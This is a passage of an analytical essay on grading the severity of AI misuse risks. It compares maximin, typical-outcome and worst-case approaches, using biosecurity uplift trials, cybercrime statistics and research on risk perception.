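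Whether misuse meets the first condition depends on the kind of misuse. Fraud and ordinary cybercrime happen often enough for analysts to estimate their frequency, so maximin is the wrong rule for them. For an AI-assisted attack of a kind that has never happened, any single probability would be close to a guess. Even then, assessors may face what Sunstein calls "bounded" uncertainty, in which they can say that a probability lies between, for example, 1 and 5 percent, but nothing more precise. If the upper end of that range is tiny, Harsanyi's objection applies again.

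Whether the second condition is met depends on what the developer would give up. Withholding a whole model would sacrifice large benefits in medicine, science and ordinary work, and a developer can hardly claim to care little about those. Refusing a narrow set of requests about building weapons sacrifices much less, because few people have a legitimate need for the answers. Cybersecurity is a harder case because the ability to find flaws in software helps the people who repair them as well as the people who exploit them. Restricting it could leave hospitals and power companies less safe.

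An attack on the scale of COVID-19 clearly meets the third condition, unlike one that steals a few thousand dollars. But maximin compares options, so the worst outcome of restricting the model matters too. If attackers could get the same help from a rival's model, the worst outcome would be the same whether or not the developer restricted its own, and maximin would give it no reason to restrict. The rule therefore works better for a government that can bind every developer, or for the first company to reach a dangerous capability, than for a company that is catching up.

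The fourth condition again requires the assessor to decide which disasters are credible. An assessor who counts disasters with no supporting evidence can use maximin to justify almost any restriction, while one who requires a past example will exclude every new kind of disaster. The evidence standard in the 1986 US environmental rule would avoid both errors.

AI misuse seems to meet all four conditions in only a few cases, mainly where a narrow restriction could prevent a credible mass-casualty attack while giving up little. Developers would have to keep the list of such cases short. Sunstein imagines a society facing up to 1,000 potential catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser dangers, some of them 90 percent likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the likely dangers.

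## Why grade a capability by the typical outcome of realistic attempts?

The argument for grading by the typical outcome is that severity should reflect what real attackers usually achieve with an AI system. An assessor who looks only at extremes will overrate attacks that nearly always fail and overlook harms that happen every day, such as fraud. Sunstein describes a similar mistake in an imagined society that neglects likely dangers because it has spent everything on preventing one possible catastrophe.

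Evidence can also prove a grade based on typical outcomes wrong, whereas no number of failed attempts can refute the claim that a disaster was possible. If an assessor says that most attempts with a capability will fail, for example, a trial or a year of police records can show otherwise.

### From what is possible to what people do

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, describe three stages for judging whether people are likely to misuse an AI system:

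- **Plausibility:** testers find out whether the system can do the harmful thing at all, even once.
- **Performance:** researchers measure how well, how reliably and how cheaply it does so, compared with the tools attackers already have.
- **Observed use:** investigators look for people who are really using the system this way, and record who they are, what they do and how often.

Each stage can overturn the conclusion of the one before. In 2023, MIT students alarmed policymakers by getting a chatbot to suggest possible pandemic pathogens. The exercise showed that the risk was plausible, but Goldstein and Sastry point out that nobody had checked whether the chatbot was more useful than a search engine. Later studies that made this comparison had less clear-cut results. Observed use can also differ from predictions. In the 1980s, American analysts feared that public encryption code would help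 the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

Estimating a typical outcome requires evidence from the later stages, whereas an assessor can estimate a maximum credible harm after the first stage alone by adding a guess about the consequences. But the framework addresses likelihood, and a summary published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the two researchers leave severity to others. They do note that observed misuse can show how grave the harm is. Their work therefore supports collecting evidence about real attempts, but does not settle whether severity should be graded by the typical result of those attempts.

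They also acknowledge that much misuse goes undetected and that the hidden cases may differ from the known ones. If the most capable attackers are also the best at hiding, the known cases will understate how capable the typical attacker is. And use can be observed only after release, which is a serious drawback if the first successful attack could kill thousands of people.

### What three groups of attackers achieved

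Individuals and private groups have carried out few chemical or biological attacks, and those attacks did far less harm than people feared.

In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a commune in Oregon, contaminated food at ten restaurants in a nearby town. They hoped to win a county election by keeping other voters at home. They made 751 people ill and put at least 45 in hospital, but nobody died and the election plan failed.

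Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had thousands of members, trained scientists and a lot of money. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread disease and, as far as anyone knows, made nobody ill. Its chemical attacks killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in 1995, counting victims who died years later. More than 5,000 people sought treatment after the Tokyo attack, many of them with mild symptoms.

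The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States, and five of them died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him.

The median death toll per attempt is 0. The Tokyo attack clearly harmed enough people to pass California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Oregon attack would fall just short even if every hospital stay counted as a serious injury. No attempt came near OpenAI's threshold of thousands killed or gravely injured.

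The obvious reply is that this is very little evidence. Even if ten serious groups had tried to cause mass deaths and all had failed, each could have had a 26 percent chance of success, because ten failures in a row would then happen about one time in 20. The real record is weaker evidence than that, since most of these attackers weren't trying to kill as many people as they could. The Oregon group wanted its neighbours too ill to vote. The anthrax letters included advice to take penicillin, which suggests the sender wasn't seeking the highest possible death toll. Only Aum clearly wanted to kill on a large scale.

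### Skill and organisation

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists to offer a general explanation for the failures. She argues that the greatest barrier is expertise, because living organisms behave unpredictably and working with them takes tacit knowledge, skill that written instructions do not convey. Teams hold this knowledge as much as individuals do, so a programme needs stable staff and managers who let people share what they learn. A secret programme limits that sharing because it has to keep its people apart to avoid detection. Even governments with large budgets rarely got the results they expected. Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of weapons programmes, has argued that threat assessments pay too much attention to materials and published information, and too little to how people work in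 laboratories.

This explains Aum's biological failures fairly well, but not the anthrax letters, if the FBI was right about the sender. He had the expertise, so the low death toll probably reflects what he wanted to do or how he did it.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but learning to work out why an experiment has failed in a way nobody has documented takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but think critics exaggerate the rest. Basic competence is not rare, since universities in the United States awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

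Their reply deals with individual skill much better than with organisation. A graduate who can do laboratory work still has to recruit people, keep them quiet and hold a project together for months. AI could also weaken that barrier by letting one person do work that used to need a team. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons addresses this possibility, since it covers systems that could replace scarce experts.

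Automation might also reduce the need for manual skill. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. He thinks such laboratories can lower the practical expertise their users need. But people built and stocked AutoDNA and dealt with some of its equipment failures, and its designers did not show that a novice could use it for anything dangerous.

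### A trial with 153 novices

According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 could outperform 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial so far to find out, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

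The study recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks used harmless materials and together modelled the work of producing a virus.

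The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When they pooled all five tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

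The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at such low success rates. The researchers had assumed when planning it that 18.8 percent of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial's planning figures also show a problem with grading by the median. If the trial had gone as assumed, AI would have more than doubled the number of people who succeeded, but most participants would still have failed. The typical outcome would have been failure in both groups, so an assessor who graded by it would have recorded no change.

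It is also hard to say how realistic these attempts were. Participants didn't have to buy materials, build a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they had only eight weeks and could not study between sessions, whereas a determined attacker could take a year. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could enable.

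### Later studies

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also tested models from around mid-2025 but got a very different result. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, although the AI models alone often did even better.

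The difference is most likely due to the kind of work involved. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials with novices may miss the attackers whom AI helps most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence of real-world uplift as mixed.

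In November, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, re-examined the chat logs and notebooks from the laboratory trial. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), reports that bad advice from the models explains part of the disappointing result. They looked at one core task, which began with a decision that participants could make entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 then used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. That puts the success rate for the hands-on part as high as 41 percent, about twice what it had seemed.

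According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 had received good advice and 41 percent had then succeeded, about 25 people, or roughly a third of the whole AI group, would have finished the task instead of 12. Even then, the typical participant would have failed, and the estimate is probably too high because people who spotted bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory.

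Trials with newer models have mostly tested planning. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning exercise with its Claude Mythos Preview model and 0.37 with the internet alone, but that no plan was fully workable. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether novices planned better with the company's new model than with Kimi K3, an existing model. The trial included no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

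Earlier laboratory trials were tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two. One had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift, and the other had ten and found a trend in favour of AI. No trial as large as the one in Boston appears to have reported results for the models of 2026, so nobody has good evidence of what a typical novice could do in a laboratory with current models.

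A much larger uplift in such a trial would not raise the danger proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is a judgement, but it fits the view that laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles.

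### Fraud and ordinary cybercrime

Cybercrime provides far more evidence of what attackers usually achieve. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, according to figures cited by Anterola and colleagues. The average loss was about $19,300 per complaint, but the median is lower because many victims reported no loss.

About 52,000 average complaints would add up to the $1 billion that California requires from a single incident. Yet losses reported to the FBI for the year total more than $16 billion, which exceeds the $10 billion that American officials attributed to NotPetya, the most expensive cyberattack on record. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's figure as a lower bound, because many victims never report. They cite a worldwide estimate, which also includes spending on defence, of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent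 interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

These figures are the strongest evidence that grading by worst cases can neglect frequent harms. If AI made fraud and other internet crime a tenth more lucrative, reported American losses would rise by about $1.7 billion a year. That increase would not meet a threshold based on single catastrophes, because no individual crime would come close to being one.

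Grading by the typical outcome would also miss the total harm from fraud. Most scam messages earn nothing, so the median attempt does no harm, however much money the successful ones bring in. The median loss among successful frauds would be small but positive, and it would stay the same if AI doubled the number of victims. Capability B gets a high grade for its typical outcome only because 60 percent of its attempts succeed, and most fraud does not succeed that often. To capture such harms, an assessor has to add them up.

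The most recent evidence suggests that AI has so far increased the number of real attacks more than it has changed their nature. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. An assessor who had planned only for unprecedented attacks would not have been prepared for these.

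But these attackers were often using cheap open models or illegally resold access. OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that the best models could already do more than criminals were doing with the ones they had. The agency's finding is good evidence about what attackers were doing in autumn 2026, but much weaker evidence about what they will do once they have models like Astra.

### How quickly the measurements age

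Evidence about typical outcomes takes time to collect, and AI systems improve in the meantime. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026. GPT-5 came out during the trial, so participants could use it only for about the last two weeks. Goldstein and Sastry call this the problem of projection: people who had no use for one generation of a system may adopt the next.

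One response is to forecast how typical outcomes will change, but forecasters have a poor record. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that nearly everyone had underestimated its progress. The public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

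Assessors should not always assume more harm than the latest trial shows, because forecasters have also overestimated how much AI helps in the laboratory. Before the results of the 2025 trial came out, experts and superforecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, over five times the actual share. They also expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no clear difference. People seem to underestimate how fast models improve on tests but overestimate how much that improvement helps a beginner with physical work.

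Before a developer releases a new model, nobody has misused it, and a laboratory trial could take longer than the developer is willing to wait. The developer will therefore have to take any typical outcome it uses from an older model or a forecast.

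## Do worst cases inflate risk?

A developer with no record of misuse to measure often reasons from a worst case instead, and critics say this makes dangers look larger than they are. Worst cases inflate risk when an assessor gives them the wrong probability, builds them from several cautious guesses at once, or presents them to people who then forget about probability. A large number isn't an exaggeration in itself, since the maximum credible harm of the hypothetical capability A is 10,000 units however rarely anyone causes it.

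### The worst harm with the wrong probability

An assessor who multiplies A's one-in-ten chance of success by the harm from its worst result gets 1,000 units per attempt. This is about 91 times the true expected harm of 10.99 units, because only one in a hundred successes produces the worst result.

The same shortcut gives the right answer for capability B (0.6 × 30 = 18), because all of B's successes do the same damage. In general, the shortcut overstates expected harm by a factor equal to the worst harm divided by the average harm per success, so the error is largest for heavy-tailed risks. This error can also reverse a ranking. The assessor would think A about 56 times as risky as B, even though B's expected harm per attempt is about 1.6 times A's.

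Real figures can produce an error of similar size. Clauset and colleagues fitted a curve to the death tolls of terrorist attacks. On that curve, attacks that kill at least ten people kill 35 on average. An analyst who multiplied the chance of such an attack by the death toll in New York on 11 September 2001 would overstate the expected deaths by a factor of about 79.

If the assessor of capability A multiplies the harm of the worst result by that result's own probability, one in 1,000, the estimate of expected harm is 10 units per attempt, which is slightly too low because it leaves out the smaller successes. So a worst case doesn't inflate expected harm if the assessor pairs it with the right probability.

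Some official methods could give a high risk score to an attack that had no chance of happening. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, describe how the US Department of Homeland Security often scored terrorist targets. Officials gave each target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the two scores. A target with 80 points for vulnerability and consequences but no chance of attack would therefore outrank one with 50 points and a certain attack. Multiplying the scores would have given the first target a zero.

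Outsiders often can't tell whether an AI developer has made a similar mistake. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a rating of developers' published policies, scores one company 10 percent on how it prioritises severe and probable risks. The company ranks capabilities partly by "potential impact", but doesn't explain how it weighs severity against probability.

### Caution multiplied by caution

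Assessors usually estimate the harm from a new kind of attack by multiplying several uncertain factors, such as the number of attackers, the chance that each succeeds and the damage per success. If they pick a cautious value for every factor, the result is far more cautious than any single value, an effect called compounding conservatism.

Suppose an assessor multiplies the 95th percentiles of three independent factors. Each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and all three logarithms have the same standard deviation, σ.

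- On the log scale, each 95th percentile lies 1.645σ above the median, and multiplying the factors adds their logs. The estimate therefore lies 3 × 1.645σ = 4.935σ above the median of the product.
- The standard deviation of the summed logs is only √3 × σ, or 1.732σ, because high values of one factor tend to coincide with ordinary values of the others.
- Dividing 4.935 by 1.732 gives 2.85 standard deviations, which is roughly the 99.8th percentile.

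The assessor meant to leave a 1 in 20 chance that the truth was worse than the estimate, but left a chance of only about 1 in 460. With five factors, the chance would be about 1 in 8,500.

The excess can be very large. If each factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median, the assessor's estimate is 1,000 times the product's median. The product's actual 95th percentile is only about 54 times its median, and its average is about 19 times the median.

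These figures change a lot if the factors are correlated:

| Correlation between each pair of logs | Percentile the estimate reaches | Chance that the truth is worse |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 99.997 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 0 | 99.8 | 1 in 460 |
| 0.5 | 97.8 | 1 in 45 |
| 1 | 95 | 1 in 20 |

In AI misuse, the factors that determine harm could be positively or negatively correlated. A group skilled enough to make a weapon is probably also better at hiding the work and using the result, so high values tend to occur together and compounding inflates the estimate less. But more ambitious attacks may fail more often. In that case, an assessor who combines a high success rate with a high death toll is describing an attack that hardly ever happens.

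Positive correlation also misleads assessors who try to avoid exaggeration. Multiplying the factors' averages gives the average of their product when the factors are independent. In the example, this gives about 19 times the median, but at a correlation of 0.5 the true average is about 357 times the median. The supposedly neutral estimate is then 19 times too low, while the very cautious one is less than three times too high.

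The best-known complaint about compounding concerns American estimates of cancer risk. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) point out that if a risk is the product of five independent factors and assessors use twice the expected value of each, their estimate will be 32 times the expected risk. They found an even longer series of cautious assumptions at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. Its estimates of the greatest risk to any individual assumed someone who spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It used results from the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal, and it converted doses from mice to people by a method that made the estimate about 13 times as high as the alternative would have.

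Each of these choices can be defended, but senior officials usually saw only the final number, and few realised how many upward adjustments it contained. For one dry-cleaning chemical, analysts considered just two values for each of three factors, and their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest.

Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, make a narrower complaint about the federal programme for cleaning up contaminated land. The EPA wanted assessors to estimate a "reasonable maximum exposure", which is similar to the reasonable worst case. Burmaster and Harris argue that the agency's guidelines compounded cautious assumptions, which pushed estimates beyond that target and led to clean-ups far more protective than the agency's standard of acceptable risk required. The EPA had set that standard openly, but the compounded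 assumptions made it stricter in practice without anyone having to justify the change.

Nichols and Zeckhauser's main worry is that assessors exaggerate some risks more than others, which can change how the risks rank in a way that equal exaggeration would not. In one of their examples, chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who restricts B may push people towards the more dangerous chemical.

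Comparisons between kinds of AI misuse are open to the same error. Records of complaints and losses limit how far anyone can exaggerate ordinary fraud. Nothing comparable limits estimates for a biological attack that has never happened, so assessors have more room to overstate a threat when they know less about it.

In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration disputes a charge by members of Congress that risk assessors are too cautious overall. Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves describe an estimate that was probably too low. When the EPA calculated how many deaths from heart disease and strokes it could prevent by cutting lead in petrol, it counted only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data covered only them. It still estimated that the cut might prevent 5,000 deaths a year.

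Combining several cautious assumptions also does no harm when the result is reassuring. OpenAI's strengthened version of gpt-oss scored below a model that had fallen short of the company's threshold, and more realistic assumptions could only have lowered its score. If the strengthened version had exceeded the threshold, OpenAI would have needed a second assessment to learn whether the model or the assumptions accounted for the result.

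### Fear and detail

Even a correctly calculated worst case can mislead people who pay little attention to its probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested this by asking people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imaginary experiment. For some, the experiment carried a chance of losing $20, and for others a chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock".

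| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid losing $20 | Median payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $1 | $7 |
| 99 percent | $18 | $10 |

As the probability rose 99-fold, from a remote chance to near certainty, people paid 18 times as much to avoid losing the money but only about 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock.

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, reports those figures and describes his own, more realistic experiment. He asked 83 University of Chicago law students the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. He randomly divided them into four groups, varying whether the risk was one in a million or one in 100,000 and whether the question just mentioned cancer or called it "very gruesome and intensely painful".

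Students given the plain description offered an average of $71 to remove the smaller risk and $194 to remove the larger one, an increase of 173 percent. Those given the gruesome description offered $133 and $241, an increase of 81 percent. This pattern fits Sunstein's theory that strong emotion makes people less sensitive to probability, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with about 20 students in each group. There is stronger evidence that students overall offered only about twice as much to remove a risk ten times larger.

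Later experiments replaced imaginary harms with real ones, and their results conflict. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns and colleagues (2007) had people choose between lotteries that delivered electric shocks. The participants weighted probabilities much as people in earlier studies had for losses of money, so the gap that Rottenstreich and Hsee found may be partly due to their use of imaginary outcomes. But in *Money does not stink*, which used real unpleasant smells and matched losses of money, people were less sensitive to probability when the penalty was a smell than when it was money.

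There is better support for the more modest claim that people struggle to distinguish between small probabilities. Sunstein cites a study in which people offered about the same amount for insurance whether the risk was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. A minister or company director who hears that an AI-assisted attack has a "very small" chance of killing thousands may therefore react in much the same way whichever of those probabilities is meant. That reaction could be indifference rather than alarm. Sunstein also cites a study in which 90 percent of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying on a single car journey was 0.00000025, apparently because they treated that chance as zero.

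Detail can also distort judgements of probability. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students in Canada to estimate the chances of events in the following year. Half were asked about a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and the rest about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2 percent for the general flood and 3.1 percent for the Californian one. The Californian flood can't be more likely, because it would also be a flood in North America. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this error the conjunction fallacy.

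Professionals did no better. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman gave similar questions to 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension at 0.47 percent, more than three times as high. Adding the invasion made the scenario less likely but more convincing, because it gave a reason for the suspension.

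A threat model for AI misuse is a story of this kind. It may seem more believable the more carefully an analyst fills in the causal path that OpenAI's plausibility test requires. Yet an attack that needs ten steps to go right, each with an independent 80 percent chance, succeeds only about 11 percent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to judge probability. Asking how many attempts in 1,000 would end as the scenario describes can partly correct the problem, since people make the conjunction error much less often when they think in counts.

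### The cost of preparing for nightmares

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010) defines worst-case thinking as imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He objects that it ignores half of any cost-benefit comparison, makes people prove that a disaster is impossible, and rewards ignorance by replacing knowledge with imagination.

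He also argues that worst-case thinking can justify opposite policies. A nuclear power station might melt down, but without it a country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. Decisions about AI that finds software flaws have the same problem, since releasing it and withholding it could each leave hospitals open to attack. Comparing the two worst cases can't settle the decision without some idea of how likely each is.

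Mueller and Stewart, a political scientist and an engineer, tried to measure what worst-case thinking had cost the United States. By their count, the country spent over $1 trillion more on domestic security in the decade after the September 11 attacks than it would have if spending had stayed at earlier levels. Some of the fears behind the spending were greatly exaggerated. Intelligence agencies estimated at first that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the country, but by 2005 the FBI and other agencies reported that they had found no true sleeper cells.

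To judge whether the extra spending was worthwhile, Mueller and Stewart multiplied the yearly probability of a successful attack, the loss it would cause and the share of the risk that the spending removed. They set the yearly cost at $75 billion and generously assumed that it removed 45 percent of the risk. To break even, the measures would have to face about $167 billion a year in losses from attacks that would otherwise succeed. The frequency this requires depends on the size of the attack:

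| Loss per attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion, about the scale of the 2005 London bombings | 33 a year |
| $200 billion, about the scale of September 11 | About 1 a year |
| $5 trillion, a nuclear explosion in a city centre | 1 every 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart conclude that the spending was excessive, and this holds under some fairly pessimistic assumptions. One attack on the scale of September 11 every ten years and one nuclear explosion every hundred would cause only $70 billion a year in losses. But the bottom row shows that the conclusion depends heavily on a probability nobody can measure well. Someone who thought terrorists would destroy a city centre every 30 years without the spending could accept all the arithmetic and still defend the whole budget.

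Mueller and Stewart's evidence that terrorism is a small danger also has a gap. They note that Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year outside war zones in the years after the September 11 attacks, fewer than the 320 a year who drowned in bathtubs in the United States alone. That count begins just after the deadliest attack on record. They also cite a longer count, in which international terrorism of every kind killed an average of 420 people a year from 1968 to 2006.

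Too much caution can also lead to deaths. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that delays and extra costs at airports caused 500 or more additional road deaths a year because some Americans drove instead of flying. An AI developer that blocks medical or security questions because of an exaggerated worst case could do similar harm, and nobody would record it as a result of the safeguard.

### The argument over AI

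In AI, much of the criticism concerns how much the technology adds to a danger that already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this the marginal risk. They were writing about open models, which anyone can download and modify, and they set out six steps for assessing one:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
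2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then examined seven studies of misuse, on subjects from biological weapons to voice-cloning scams, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies didn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though they didn't conclude that the studies were wrong.

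This approach corrects a kind of inflation that careful arithmetic alone would not. We assumed that all of capability A's harm comes from the AI system. Suppose instead that attackers without AI already caused the 10,000-unit result nine times in ten years, and that AI raised this to ten times. The worst case would still be 10,000 units, but AI would add 1,000 units a year of expected harm, out of a total of 10,000 units a year from such attacks.

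Estimates of marginal risk can go out of date quickly. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, partly because they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By autumn 2026 OpenAI's Astra could turn unknown flaws in well-protected software into working attacks, and British officials had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted hacking, often with cheap open models. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that the risk would change as models and defences did. They also acknowledged that their method can't account for dangers nobody yet understands, which worry worst-case planners most.

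Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make a broader case against policies built around extreme scenarios. They expect AI to change society roughly as earlier technologies did, and describe their forecast as "what we view as the median outcome". They take catastrophes seriously but prefer to prepare for them by building resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. According to a summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they want the main defences against misuse to be downstream of AI models, where people apply the models.

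Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor dispute both their forecast and their use of a median. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a profound jump in capabilities and rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. If that is right, Narayanan and Kapoor have the wrong median. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks they may be roughly right about jobs in 2035 but are answering the wrong question. She wants to know whether AI might transform human life more than any earlier technology, which a median forecast can't show. She nevertheless accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders need to advance as fast as attackers.

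Narayanan and Kapoor continued the exchange in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to Thompson, a critic who found their framework useful for economics but was unconvinced about safety. They argue that governments must either invest heavily in resilience or be forced into more onerous and less effective measures, such as trying to stop capable models from spreading. They call nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint".

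The British evidence from autumn 2026 partly supports them, since officials thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks they had seen. But planning for resilience still requires a worst case. A government that wants to withstand a biological attack has to decide how many patients its hospitals should be able to treat, and it can't work that out from the median outcome, which may be no attack at all.

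### When the worst case is too mild

Defenders of worst cases can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a severity grade describes how bad an outcome would be, not how likely it is. Schneier criticizes acting as though the worst outcome were certain, but an assessor can grade capability A at 10,000 units without doing that.

In practice, people often read a severity rating as a measure of risk, as software teams do with severity scores despite being told not to. The experiments on fear and detail suggest that a printed warning will have a limited effect, and that even a printed probability may not affect readers' judgment if it is very small. A comparison might work better. Sunstein reports a study in which people reacted far more strongly to nuclear waste than to radon, a natural radioactive gas, when the risk was the same. Comparing the risks with normal levels reduced the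 gap, though it remained large.

Planners also set some worst cases too low. In July 2009, British officials published a worst case for swine flu that was about 140 times the eventual death toll. Their later worst case for an emerging disease was only 200 deaths, but Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people. Discounting every official worst case because of the swine flu overestimate would have made the later underestimate worse.

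The psychology of scenarios helps explain how the two errors can occur together. Tversky and Kahneman observe that scenarios lead people to judge an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. An assessor who writes one vivid account of a biological attack may overrate that attack and underrate everything else. If 20 other independent routes to disaster each had a one-in-1,000 chance a year, the chance of at least one would be about 2 percent a year, and the assessor might not have written a scenario for any of them.

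## Can expected harm replace both?

Expected harm gives some weight to every outcome, so a grade based on it can reflect the rare disasters that a typical outcome leaves out as well as the daily fraud missing from a worst case. An assessor estimates the harm an AI system adds by subtracting the average yearly harm without the system from the average with it. Since 2025, researchers have begun to do this calculation with real figures.

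### From a limit on risk to an average

Anterola and colleagues credit Koessler and colleagues with recommending expected harm as the natural measure for misuse thresholds. Koessler and colleagues' 2024 paper mainly proposed that developers state how much risk is too much and use that limit to help decide which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Because estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable, Koessler and colleagues wanted developers to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, which risk estimates would inform but not determine.

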